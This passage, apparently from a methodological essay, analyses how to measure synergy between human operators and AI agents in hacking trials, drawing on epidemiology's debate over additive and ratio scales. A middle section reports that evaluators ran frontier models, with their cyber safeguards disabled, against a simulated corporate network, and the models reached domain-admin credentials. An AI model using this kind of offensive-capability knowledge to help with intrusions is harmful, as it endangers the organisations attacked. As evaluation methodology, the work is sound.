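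The chance of failing all ten tries is the single-try failure rate raised to the tenth power. The benchmark's failure rate falls from 63.2% to 1.0%, and the actual rate for experts with the agent falls from 50% to 0.1%. Experts with the agent still beat the benchmark, by 99.9% to 99.0%, but the margin shrinks from 13 percentage points to less than 1. They stay ahead for any number of tries, because raising two numbers between 0 and 1 to the same power never changes which is larger.

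Real retries are seldom independent. An operator who doesn't know a technique on one attempt probably won't know it on the next, and an agent that misreads a target may misread it the same way each time. Patched software stays patched across attempts. Operators also learn from failures, which raises the success rate of later tries, and defenders who notice an early attempt may block later ones. This last problem didn't arise in AISI's earlier ranges, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

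In the extreme case, each operator either always succeeds or always fails, so ten tries produce the same rates as one and the additive interaction stays at +10 points. The true value can also fall outside the range from −44 to +10, because retries may be more closely correlated in some groups than in others. If novices with the agent are all-or-nothing while the other three groups have independent tries, the success rate of novices with the agent stays at 25% and the additive interaction over ten tries is +26 points. If only experts with the agent are all-or-nothing, their rate stays at 50%, far below the benchmark's 99.0%, and the sign of that comparison reverses. A researcher who wants to know what happens over ten tries has to let operators make ten tries, or at least enough to estimate how closely the results of repeated tries are correlated.

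### Floors and ceilings

Repeated attempts, easy milestones and strong agents all push success rates towards 100%. If novices with an agent succeed 95% of the time, experts with the agent can do at most 5 points better. The additive interaction, (p11 − p01) − (p10 − p00), must then be negative if expertise alone adds more than 5 points. In the four-cell example, expertise alone adds 15 points, so the interaction would be −10 points at best. The negative value correctly shows that the agent has removed most of the experts' advantage in success rates on this target. But it is little evidence of how well experts use the agent, because it would be negative whether they guided the agent brilliantly or left it alone.

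The odds ratio has no such limit, but near the ceiling it becomes very hard to estimate. If the agent raises novices' success rate from 5% to 95%, it multiplies their odds by 361. Experts who start at 20% would need a success rate above 98.9% with the agent for a positive odds-ratio interaction. In 50 attempts at 98.9%, the most likely result is no failures, which makes the estimated odds infinite, and one failure more or less could decide the sign of the interaction.

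When success rates are near zero, the additive interaction is too small to see. If neither expertise nor the agent ever lowers the success rate, the size of the interaction can't exceed the success rate of experts with the agent. When that rate is 1%, the interaction lies between −1 and +1 percentage points. A near-zero interaction on a very hard target is therefore weak evidence that expertise and the agent combine without synergy on easier targets.

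### Agents that reach the ceiling alone

By December 2026, some agents were reaching a 100% success rate without a human operator, even on a range that AISI had built to be difficult. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that both models solved this simulated company network, which has no planted route, in every completed run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, counts 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early.

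The models started on a machine with network access but no login credentials. They had to recover the hash (a scrambled form) of the password for the main administrator account in the company's research domain, which would give them control of its Windows systems. The defences included endpoint protection, signed or encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for privileged administration, according to Zorz. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

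Several conditions made the task easier than attacking a real company. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and no security team watched the network or responded to alerts. Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, was off, and the software lacked recent patches. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal servers earlier than intended, so AISI described their starting point as "assumed compromise". But the models had no internet access, which probably made the task harder.

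The sample is also small. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, using a 95% confidence interval. All of the runs used the same network, so they don't measure how often the model would succeed against others. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Its 52% on evasion suggests that the success rate might be lower on a range with active defenders, which would leave experts more room to help.

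The Jakarta Post reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can probably do more than the test showed. That is consistent with a ceiling effect, since a model that always succeeds can't score higher even if it becomes more capable. Zorz notes AISI's view that a human steering the agent could improve the results, but the success rate on Zero Energy was already 100% and couldn't rise further.

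AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so nobody can calculate an interaction from Zero Energy. But a novice who could start GPT-6.2 Astra under the same conditions and leave it alone would presumably succeed about as often as the model did. With novices and experts both near 100% with the agent, the additive interaction would be roughly the negative of the experts' advantage without it. GPT-5.6 Sol would cause the opposite problem, because success rates in a trial would stay at 0% unless the human operators could make up for its failures. OpenAI's models went from never succeeding on this range with GPT-5.6 Sol to always succeeding with GPT-6 Astra.

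Results with the same yes-or-no score can still differ in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The five hours in some headlines refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which Engadget puts at 5 hours and 18 minutes. If AISI had stopped every run after eight hours, the limit for the human participants in RAND's trial, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded at least once but in no more than half of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra would have succeeded in fewer than half.

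## Why have epidemiologists argued over the scale, and which arguments hold?

Epidemiologists have argued since the 1970s over whether to judge interaction by adding risks or by multiplying ratios. One of their standard examples is lung cancer among people exposed to asbestos, cigarette smoke or both. VanderWeele and Knol take these risks from a study by Hilt and colleagues (1986), and the last two columns follow from them:

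| | No asbestos | Asbestos | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | 0.11% | 0.67% | 0.56 points | 6.1 |
| Smoker | 0.95% | 4.50% | 3.55 points | 4.7 |

If the two effects added, smokers exposed to asbestos would have a lung cancer risk of 1.51%. Their actual risk was 4.50%, so the additive interaction is +2.99 percentage points. But if the risk ratios multiplied, the risk would be 5.79%, which is higher than the actual figure, so the risk-ratio interaction is 0.78. The odds-ratio interaction is almost the same, at 0.80, because lung cancer was rare in all four groups.

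A larger study of the same two exposures, by Hammond and colleagues (1979), followed 17,800 asbestos workers and compared them with 73,763 other men. *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity*, by Thompson and Zhao, gives lung cancer death rates of 11.3 per 100,000 with neither exposure, 54.6 with asbestos alone, 121.1 with smoking alone and 601.9 with both. The additive interaction is about +438 deaths per 100,000, but the risk-ratio interaction is 1.03, and Thompson and Zhao found no evidence of interaction with their ratio models. They had to rebuild the data by assuming that 28% of the men in each group smoked, so their significance tests are approximate. Both studies therefore show strong synergy on the additive scale, but on the risk-ratio scale the smaller study shows mild antagonism and the larger one shows almost no interaction.

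### The argument from counting cases

According to Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, epidemiologists in the 1970s, notably Rothman (1974, 1976), measured synergy as the amount by which the joint risk exceeded the risk expected from adding the separate effects. Others objected that "synergy" and "interaction" could mean several different things. Two 1980 papers, one by Saracci and one by Rothman, Greenland and Walker, tried to separate these meanings. They distinguished the statistical question of whether a model needs an extra term, the biological question of how causes work together, public health decisions, and individual decisions. For both kinds of decision they recommended the additive scale, as Blot and Day had in 1979, arguing that the costs of such decisions depend on how many cases occur.

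The asbestos data show why. If the risks are causal and removing asbestos would lower a person's risk to that of similar people who were never exposed, removing it from the homes of 1,000 smokers would prevent about 36 cancers, compared with about 6 for 1,000 non-smokers. A health department that went by risk ratios would start with the non-smokers, because asbestos multiplies their risk by more.

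VanderWeele and Knol make the same point with a scarce drug. Suppose the drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in patients with one genotype and from 4% to 10% in patients with another. The risk ratio is 2.5 in both groups, so a doctor who looked only at ratios would have no reason to prefer either. But 100 doses would cure three extra patients in the first group and six in the second. If the drug raised the second group's cure rate only to 9%, the risk ratio there would be 2.25 and the doctor would choose the first group, even though 100 doses would still cure five extra patients in the second group and only three in the first.

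An absence of interaction on the ratio scale can mislead in practice too. Factor V Leiden is a genetic mutation that raises the risk of blood clots, as do oral contraceptives. A 1994 study by Vandenbroucke and colleagues found almost no interaction between the two in risk ratios. VanderWeele and Knol warn that a woman might conclude from this that her genotype doesn't matter when she decides whether to take the pill. But women with the mutation start with about seven times the risk, so if the pill multiplies everyone's risk by the same factor, it adds about seven times as many clots per woman among them. If the pill quadrupled everyone's risk, it would add 3 cases per 10,000 women without the mutation, if their starting risk were 1 in 10,000, and 21 per 10,000 women with it.

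Cases that need both causes also make it harder to work out each cause's share of the total. Pearce and Greenland describe a hypothetical group of 1,000 smokers exposed to asbestos, 35 of whom develop lung cancer. One case would have occurred anyway, 4 are due to asbestos alone, 9 to smoking alone and 21 to the combination. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases and removing asbestos would prevent 25. These add up to 55, more than the 35 cases that occurred, because removing either exposure prevents the 21 joint cases. A health department that added the benefits of separate smoking and asbestos programmes would therefore count those 21 people twice.

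The argument from counting cases is sound for decisions of this kind, but only under some conditions. VanderWeele and Knol note that if a drug helps everyone and there is plenty of it, we may well want to treat both groups, so the interaction doesn't affect the choice. Every case also has to count equally, and the cost of reaching each person has to be similar. If removing asbestos from a smoker's home cost ten times as much as removing it from a non-smoker's, choosing the non-smokers would prevent more cases for the same money, since 36 is less than ten times 6.

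The aim may also be something other than preventing the most cases now. *Etramp5 as a useful serological marker in children*, a 2022 study of a mass drug campaign against malaria, disputes the claim that the absolute scale is the best one for public health. The researchers compared the prevalence of antibodies to several malaria antigens in two groups of children. They argue that absolute changes become less useful as prevalence falls, because there is less left to remove. Halving a prevalence of 40% removes 20 points, while halving one of 4% removes only 2. In their data, the antigen with the highest initial prevalence showed the largest effect in percentage points, and the only statistically significant one. They add that eliminating a disease is also a public health goal. That is a good reason to track progress towards elimination with ratios, but ratios would not help a clinic decide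 where 100 doses would prevent the most infections this year.

### Do ratios vary less than differences?

The best argument for ratios is that they often stay about the same when the underlying risk changes. Breslow and Day made this case in a 1980 monograph on case-control studies of cancer. One of their examples compares breast cancer rates in two generations of Icelandic women. At every age from the forties to the eighties, the later generation had about 1.7 times the rate of the earlier one, with ratios ranging from 1.66 to 1.81. The difference between the two rates was much less stable, rising from 27 cases per 100,000 a year among women in their forties to 91 among women in their eighties.

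Breslow and Day found similar patterns elsewhere. Men in Birmingham had about twice the rate of stomach cancer of men in Connecticut at ages 45, 55 and 65. Among more than 14,000 British patients treated with X-rays for a spinal disease, radiation multiplied deaths from leukaemia by about 4.8. This ratio varied little with age at treatment, although the number of extra deaths rose steeply with age. Breslow and Day also fitted a multiplicative model to data on alcohol, tobacco and oral cancer that Rothman and Keller published in 1972. The model matched the data about as well as sampling error allowed, so Rothman's own data could also be used to argue for the multiplicative scale.

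One exception was survivors of the atomic bombs who had been under ten at the time, who had much higher relative risks than older survivors. Breslow and Day attribute such exceptions to differences in exposure or biological susceptibility. They may be right, but almost any variation in a ratio could be explained this way, and they chose their examples to illustrate the claim.

Reviews of meta-analyses provide a broader test. A meta-analysis combines several studies of the same treatment or exposure, so researchers can check which measure varies more from study to study. VanderWeele and Knol summarise three such reviews:

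| Review | Meta-analyses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues (2000) | 125 | Risk differences varied significantly in 47%, odds ratios in 35% |
| Sterne and Egger (2001) | 78 | Risk differences varied significantly in 35%, odds ratios in 29%, risk ratios in 27% |
| Deeks and Altman (2003) | 1,889 | Risk differences varied more than odds ratios or risk ratios |

In all three reviews, ratios varied less than risk differences, but the percentages are not far apart. In both reviews that give percentages, ratios still varied significantly in more than a quarter of the meta-analyses. VanderWeele and Knol add that the tests may be better at detecting variation in risk differences than in ratios. The evidence supports the claim that ratios tend to vary less, not that they stay constant.

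Constant ratios would not undermine the argument from counting cases, because they guarantee an additive interaction whenever baseline risks differ, as with factor V Leiden. Breslow and Day accept that some readers will want differences, and show how to calculate them from ratios. If 20 unexposed people per 100,000 develop a disease each year and the relative risk is 9, exposure adds (9 − 1) × 20 = 160 cases per 100,000 a year. Breslow and Day think the advantages of analysing ratios far outweigh the inconvenience of this last step. Supporters of the additive scale could agree without changing their advice about where to send the drug.

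Epidemiologists also disagree about whether data can settle the choice of scale. Spiegelman and VanderWeele (2017), in *Evaluating Public Health Interventions*, discuss evidence that multiplicative models often fit well, so researchers who use them rarely find interactions. The paper's subtitle ends with "Let the Data Tell Us". Whitcomb and Naimi (2023), in *Interaction in Theory and in Practice*, argue that data and model fit can't determine the appropriate scale. The two papers partly address different questions. Data can show which model describes many groups with the fewest terms, which is a good reason to use that model for estimating risks, but not whether a decision-maker should care about the number of cases or the proportional change. Rarely finding interactions is also weak evidence that there are none, since most studies are too small to detect them.

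Ratios also have an advantage for testing whether an association is causal. Cornfield and colleagues proved in 1959 that if a hidden factor explains all of an observed risk ratio, that factor must be more common among exposed people by at least the same ratio. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. A gene that causes both smoking and cancer could fully explain this only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers and raised the risk at least ninefold. A risk difference gives no such simple bound. This is a strong argument for using ratios to test whether smoking causes cancer, but it has little bearing on whom to help first once we know that it does.

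### What case-control studies can and can't estimate

Odds ratios are popular largely because of case-control studies, in which researchers start with people who have a disease, find comparable people who don't, and ask both groups about past exposures. This saves them from following a huge population for years to find a few cases. But because the researchers choose how many healthy people to include, the share of their sample with the disease doesn't show how common the disease is.

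Breslow and Day give an example with a population of 10,000, in which 3,000 people are exposed to a risk factor. Over three years, 175 exposed and 207 unexposed people fall ill. The true risks are 5.8% and 3.0%, and the odds ratio is 2.03. Suppose researchers recruit all 382 patients and 382 healthy people. If the healthy recruits are representative, about 112 of them will be exposed and 270 won't. In this sample, 61% of exposed people are ill, compared with 43% of unexposed people, so the apparent difference is 18 percentage points when the true one is less than 3. The odds ratio is still about 2, because including fewer healthy people reduces the exposed and unexposed ones in the same proportion.

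Supporters of the additive scale found a partial way round the problem. Dividing the additive interaction by p00 gives a quantity that needs only risk ratios:

relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI) = RR11 − RR10 − RR01 + 1.

RR11 is the risk ratio for people with both exposures compared with people with neither, and RR10 and RR01 are the ratios for each exposure alone. If the disease is rare, odds ratios can replace the risk ratios. VanderWeele and Knol use odds ratios this way for a case-control study of breast cancer, in which the odds ratio was 1.12 for alcohol, 1.21 for a genetic variant and 2.09 for both. The RERI is 2.09 − 1.21 − 1.12 + 1 = +0.76, so the additive interaction is positive.

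The sign of the RERI is reliable, but its size needs careful interpretation. In another of their examples, the additive interaction is 2 percentage points for both men and women, but the RERI is 1 for men and 2 for women because women start with half the risk. *Interaction as Departure from Additivity in Case-Control Studies* (2003) warns that researchers generally can't estimate the additive interaction from case-control studies, and that substitutes like the RERI have their own problems when a model includes other variables such as age. The case-control argument therefore correctly describes a limit of those studies, but it gives no reason to prefer odds ratios when a study can measure risks directly.

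Logistic regression, the usual way to analyse such studies, keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 100%, whereas models that add risks or multiply risk ratios can predict values outside that range. Software may also fail to fit those models, especially when they include continuous variables such as age. These advantages of logistic regression matter when a study has many variables, but they favour only odds ratios, since models of risk ratios have the same weaknesses as models of risk differences. They also don't determine which measure to report, because researchers can calculate risk differences from a logistic model's predicted probabilities.

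Convenience probably explains much of how epidemiologists choose a scale in practice. Standard software reports interaction in odds ratios automatically, while the additive measure takes extra work. VanderWeele and Knol cite a 2009 review by Knol and colleagues of 75 studies from five leading epidemiology journals. About 61% of the studies looked for interaction or effect modification, and only one study reported an additive measure.

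### Do disease mechanisms favour one scale?

Both sides have also appealed to biology. Rothman and others called departures from additivity "biologic interaction". A formal theory of sufficient causes (combinations of conditions that together guarantee an outcome) gives the additive scale some support, but some theories of cancer imply that risks multiply.

Siemiatycki and Thomas (1981), in *Biological models and statistical interactions*, used a disease that develops in stages to show how misleading such inferences can be. VanderWeele and Knol give an example with two independent stages that must both occur. Each normally has a 1% chance, so the normal risk of disease is 1% × 1% = 0.01%. One factor raises the chance of the first stage to 2%, another raises the chance of the second stage to 5%, and neither changes how the other works.

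| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Risk of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| First factor only | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Second factor only | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Both factors | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |

The risk ratios multiply exactly, but the additive interaction is +0.04 percentage points, four times the baseline risk. An epidemiologist who treated any departure from additivity as biological interaction would conclude that the two factors interact biologically, although they act on separate stages and neither affects how the other works.

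This is a good objection to inferring a biological mechanism from an additive interaction, but it doesn't show that risks multiply in general. If both factors acted on the first stage and their effects added, the chance of that stage occurring with both present would be 1% plus the two increases, and the increases in final risk would also add. To choose a scale on biological grounds, researchers would need to know which stages the factors affect, which is usually what they are trying to find out.

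Researchers can't reliably infer the biological mechanism from the data either. Thompson suggested in 1991 that, without biological interaction, risks should multiply when a disease needs several stages and add when a single harmful event is enough. VanderWeele and Knol reply that risks may also add in a multistage disease if the factors partly counteract each other, and multiply in a single-event disease if the factors reinforce each other, so the same four risks can fit either kind of disease. Saracci had doubted in 1980 that such simple models could closely reflect the sequence of events that leads to disease, though he supported the additive scale for public health.

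Part of this dispute was about the term "biological interaction", which critics had proposed dropping from epidemiology. Pearce and Greenland imagine someone who smokes from age 18 to 20 and works with asbestos from 45 to 65. Smoking might start a process that asbestos completes decades later, so the two substances need never be in the body at the same time. Pearce and Greenland would still call the causes interdependent if some cancers required both, but they accept that "biological interaction" is a confusing name for this.

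### Where the guidance settled

By 2007, STROBE, the leading guideline for reporting observational studies, favoured absolute risks for decisions. Thompson and Zhao quote its authors as describing a "consensus that the additive scale, which uses absolute risks, is more appropriate" for public health and clinical decisions. STROBE also recommends that researchers consider translating relative risks into absolute risks over a meaningful period.

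Thompson and Zhao claim there is also a consensus that researchers should assess biological interaction itself as a departure from additivity. The STROBE passage they quote is about decisions, so it doesn't support this claim. Whitcomb and Naimi say it is still an open question which scale better represents causation, which seems fairer given the trouble with multistage diseases.

Most later advice is to report both scales. Knol and VanderWeele (2012), in *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction*, complain that authors often give too little information for readers to judge the interaction on either scale, and they offer templates for reporting it. Whitcomb and Naimi recommend evaluating both scales and acknowledging any conflict. They add that when the goal is to find where an intervention could prevent the most disease, the additive scale is relevant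 whatever the underlying biology. Kowall and colleagues also prefer the additive scale for public health, and they say that STROBE and CONSORT, the equivalent guideline for randomised trials, both recommend reporting absolute and relative effects.

*Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes*, a 2019 paper for global health researchers, uses a small example to show why one measure isn't enough. A subsidy that raises the share of people who take a malaria test from 0.01% to 0.02% doubles testing but adds only one test per 10,000 people. Someone who saw only the ratio might pay to expand the subsidy even though it has almost no effect.

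### Which arguments carry over to hacking trials?

The case-control argument mostly does not apply to randomised hacking trials. These trials start with operators and count how many succeed, so researchers observe all four success rates and can calculate any measure from them. The argument would apply if researchers collected known breaches and checked which attackers had used agents, because they would be starting from successes and could not tell how often attackers with agents fail.

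Success is common in many hacking trials, so their odds ratios can't be used to approximate risk ratios. In the four-cell example, the odds-ratio interaction is 0.63 and the risk-ratio interaction is 0.50.

Calculating the RERI from odds ratios is reasonable for a rare disease, but it can give the wrong sign when the outcome is common. In the invented easy-target example used earlier, success rates are 50% for novices, 80% for experts, 75% for novices with the agent and 95% for experts with it. Relative to novices working alone, the odds ratios are 4 for experts, 3 for novices with the agent and 19 for experts with the agent. The RERI from these odds ratios is 19 − 4 − 3 + 1 = +13, which would mean strong positive synergy on the additive scale, but the actual additive interaction is −10 percentage points. Using risk ratios gives 1.9 − 1.6 − 1.5 + 1 = −0.2, which has the right sign.

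The multistage argument suits hacking better than it suits many diseases, because an attack often needs several steps and researchers can see them in the logs. But it supports risk ratios rather than odds ratios. Suppose, in another invented trial, that an attack has two independent steps. Expertise raises the chance of completing the first from 50% to 80%, and the agent raises the chance of completing the second from 40% to 90%. The success rates are then 20% for novices, 32% for experts, 45% for novices with the agent and 72% for experts with the agent. The risk-ratio interaction is exactly 1, as in the disease example. The additive interaction is +15 points and the odds-ratio interaction is 1.67, so both would suggest synergy even though the expert and the agent only worked on different steps. The two ratios are nearly equal for rare diseases, which may be why epidemiologists often speak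 of "the multiplicative scale" as if there were only one.

The evidence that ratios are stable applies least well to hacking trials. It comes from studies of medical treatments and cancers, such as breast cancer in Iceland, and doesn't show how an agent's effect changes from one network to another. Risk ratios can't stay constant across hacking targets of every difficulty, because on easy targets they would imply success rates above 100%. Odds ratios could stay constant, but only trials on many targets could establish that they do.

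Cornfield's argument is unnecessary for the agent's effect when a trial assigns the agent at random, but it is still useful for the effect of expertise. In the four-cell example, experts working alone succeed four times as often as novices. To explain that whole gap, a hidden trait, such as long experience with the particular software under attack, would have to be at least four times as common among the experts and make success at least four times as likely. This tests whether expertise matters at all when operators work alone, not whether it changes the agent's effect.

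The argument from counting cases applies most directly to hacking trials, with intrusions counted instead of cancers. In the four-cell example, a developer who could withhold the agent from only one of two equally large groups would prevent more intrusions by withholding it from the experts, whereas the odds ratios would favor withholding it from the novices. As with cancers, the argument assumes that the groups are equally large and the cases equally harmful. But an intrusion by an expert may do far more damage than one by a novice, and there may be many more novices than experts. With 1,000 novices and 100 experts, the agent would add 200 intrusions among the novices and 30 among the experts, even though each expert gains more from it.

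## What counts as synergy when human, agent and team are compared?

Some trials compare a human alone, an agent alone and the two as a team, rather than operators of different skill. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used these three conditions for multiple-choice exam questions. It found that a model's accuracy on its own did not predict how accurate people were when they used it, so researchers have to measure the team directly.

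The notation for the four cells still works if the first digit marks whether a human takes part and the second whether an agent does. Then p10 is the success rate of the human alone, p01 that of the agent alone and p11 that of the team. The fourth rate, p00, is zero by construction, because without a human or an agent there is no attack.

In an invented trial of this kind, the human succeeds in 20% of attempts, the agent in 30% and the team in 45%. Whether the team shows synergy depends on the benchmark:

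| Benchmark | Calculation | Expected rate | Team's 45% compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two rates | 20% + 30% | 50% | −5 points |
| Independence | 100% − (80% × 70%) | 44% | +1 point |
| Better partner | the larger of 20% and 30% | 30% | +15 points |
| Human alone | 20% | 20% | +25 points |

The first row is the additive interaction with p00 set to zero. All four comparisons are in percentage points, so their results differ because of the benchmark, not the scale.

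### The empty fourth cell

The odds-ratio interaction is undefined in this design. It is the agent's odds ratio with a human divided by its odds ratio without one. With a human, the agent raises the odds of success from 0.25 to 0.82, an odds ratio of 3.27. Without one, it raises them from 0 to 0.43, so calculating the odds ratio would mean dividing by zero. Rearranging the formula to avoid the division doesn't help, because the result is then zero for any team that sometimes fails, whether it succeeds 1% or 99% of the time.

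An analyst could put a small number in place of the zero. In this trial the interaction would then be 7.64 times whatever odds the analyst gave the empty cell:

| Success rate assumed for "neither" | Reason for choosing it | Odds-ratio interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | a small number | 0.008 |
| 1.2% | half a success and half a failure added to 40 failures | 0.09 |
| 11.6% | the rate that gives no interaction | 1 |
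| 50% | a coin toss | 7.6 |

The second row uses a common statistical correction that adds half a success and half a failure, because even if 40 people try something and all fail, their true success rate is probably not exactly zero. The 40 failures here are imaginary, however, and an analyst who imagined 400 instead would get an interaction of about 0.01.

Some tasks have a meaningful fourth cell. Random guessing correctly answers half of yes-or-no questions and a quarter of questions with four options. In a hacking trial, researchers could run a conventional vulnerability scanner on its default settings and use its success rate as p00. They could then compute the odds-ratio interaction, but the result would depend on the scanner. In the invented trial, the interaction would be 0.40 if the scanner broke into 5% of targets and 1.35 if it broke into 15%.

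### How often would both have succeeded anyway?

Pharmacologists call the independence benchmark Bliss independence, after Chester Bliss, and use it to judge combinations of drugs or poisons. Suppose one poison kills 20% of insects and another kills 30%. If they act independently, the second also kills 30% of the 80% that survive the first, for a total of 44%. Adding the two rates gives 50% because it double-counts the 6% of insects that each poison would have killed on its own.

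For a human and an agent, the sum, independence and better-partner benchmarks all estimate the share of attempts in which at least one of them would succeed working separately. They differ in how much overlap they assume between the human's successes and the agent's. The sum assumes none, the independence benchmark assumes the 6% expected by chance, and the better-partner benchmark assumes that the agent would have succeeded everywhere the human did.

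Researchers can partly measure this overlap by giving the human and the agent the same flags. Suppose half the flags are of one type and half of another, and the human and agent succeed independently within each type. Their overall rates are 20% and 30% in every row of this invented table:

| | First type (human, agent) | Second type (human, agent) | At least one succeeds | Team's 45% compared with it |
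|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both good at the same type | 40%, 60% | 0%, 0% | 38% | +7 points |
| No difference between types | 20%, 30% | 20%, 30% | 44% | +1 point |
| Good at different types | 40%, 0% | 0%, 60% | 50% | −5 points |

A benchmark calculated from overall rates would be 44% in all three cases. Flags that are hard for humans are probably often hard for agents too, so the first row seems the most realistic. If so, the usual calculation would understate the team's synergy. Calculating the benchmark flag by flag would fix this, but it requires several attempts on each flag.

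*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a theorem that synergy is generally impossible when the rule for combining the human's and the AI's answers uses only each one's overall accuracy. To achieve synergy, the rule needs some information about which partner is more likely to be right in a particular case.

### The better-partner rule

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, define synergy as doing better than both the human alone and the AI alone. They call an improvement over the human alone "human augmentation". They use the stricter definition for synergy because if one partner does better without the other, people could use that partner alone. This definition also avoids the conflict between scales, since 45% is more than 30% whether one compares probabilities, odds or log-odds.

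The preregistered meta-analysis covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two combined. It included 74 of 5,126 papers, which reported 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. Effects were measured with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results, with a correction for small samples. On average, the combinations did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) but better than humans alone (g = 0.64). For a yes-or-no outcome, g is about −0.23 when the better partner succeeds 30% of the time and the team succeeds 20% of the time.

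The effect varied widely around this average. The combination outperformed both the human and the AI when humans were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One experiment that used the same design for several tasks found both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In more than 95% of the systems studied, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it, which would explain both patterns.

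*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer analysis of generative AI, found the same pattern, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. Across 1,955 effect sizes, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of these came with a measurement of the AI alone, and there the combinations did worse than the better partner (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Studies that divided the work between human and AI tended to show more synergy, though this comparison was exploratory. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so the data may contain errors. Not every study finds augmentation, either. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), teams with AI assistance did no better than teams without it at assessing whether social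 science research could be reproduced.

I would not expect these averages to carry over to hacking.

About 85% of the effect sizes in the 2024 meta-analysis came from decision tasks, in which the human and the AI may give different answers and somebody has to choose between them. A hacking team rarely has to choose, because a captured flag is easy to verify and counts no matter who captured it. In the invented trial, if a human and an agent worked without communicating and their successes were independent, at least one of them would succeed in 44% of attempts, 14 points above the better partner's rate. A real team may get less than two full tries, however, because a human who supervises an agent has less time to attack the target.

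Hackers usually find out quickly whether an exploit has worked, and this feedback may also make hacking more favourable to teams. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies from the 2024 meta-analysis and found tentative signs of more synergy where participants learned whether their answers were right.

The better-partner rule can also make a team look worse than it is, through chance alone. If the human and the agent both truly succeed 30% of the time and each makes 40 attempts, the higher of their two observed rates will average about 34%, because taking the higher rate favors whichever partner was luckier. A team that also truly succeeds 30% of the time would then appear, on average, about 4 percentage points worse than its better partner.

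### Measuring synergy with an item-response model

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) uses "synergy" to mean an improvement over the human alone. The study used an item-response model, a type developed for exams, to analyse how 667 people performed on reasoning tasks with and without AI. In its simplest form, this is the latent-score model described earlier, in which the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty.

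Their version gives each person one ability for working alone and another for working with AI. It also estimates the difficulty of each task, so that people who get easier tasks when they have AI don't seem to benefit from it more than they did.

This approach uses the human working alone as the reference, so it needs no success rate for the empty cell. In the invented hacking trial, if every flag were equally difficult, the human's log-odds would be −1.39 and the team's −0.20. The team's gain over the human would be 1.19, which is the natural log of the odds ratio of 3.27 calculated earlier. Its gain over the agent would be 0.65.

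Adding the human's and the agent's log-odds gives −2.23, which predicts that the team would succeed 9.7% of the time, less often than either partner alone. This prediction is absurd because log-odds are zero at 50%, so the sum assumes that an attack with neither partner (the empty cell) would succeed half the time.

Riedl and Weidmann found that OpenAI's GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 23. They call these gains significant synergy, but under the 2024 meta-analysis's definitions they are augmentation, so the two studies' results are compatible.

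They also report that less able people gained most, although more able people still did best overall. Who gains most can depend on the scale. The same boost of 1.2 in log-odds would take one person from 38% to 67%, a gain of 29 points, and another from 88% to 96%, a gain of 8. If the less able people's gains were larger only in percentage points, the AI may have helped everyone equally in log-odds.

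The ability to work with AI was distinct from the ability to solve problems alone. People who were better at inferring what others know and think did better with AI but not by themselves. If the same is true of hacking, the operators who perform best without an agent may not perform best with one.

Item-response estimates should be interpreted cautiously when the test-taker is an AI. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that data from AI benchmarks often differ from the exam data the standard methods were designed for. A study with 667 people and two models can provide far more evidence about differences between people than about differences between models.

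Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that comparing people with and without AI can't distinguish additive gains from synergistic ones. They propose measuring how much information about the outcome is available only from both sources together. One common formula calculates this as the information from both sources minus the information from the more informative one. In the four-cell example, with equal numbers of attempts in each cell, the operator's skill and the agent's presence together give 0.106 bits of information about success. The agent's presence, the more informative of the two, gives 0.062 bits alone, so the synergy is 0.044 bits.

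However, the formula would still give 0.029 bits if experts with the agent succeeded 40% of the time, as adding the two effects predicts. The result is positive whenever the less informative source adds anything to the other, so the formula can't distinguish additive gains from synergistic ones either. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the formula doesn't suit every kind of data and that no alternative is best for all purposes.

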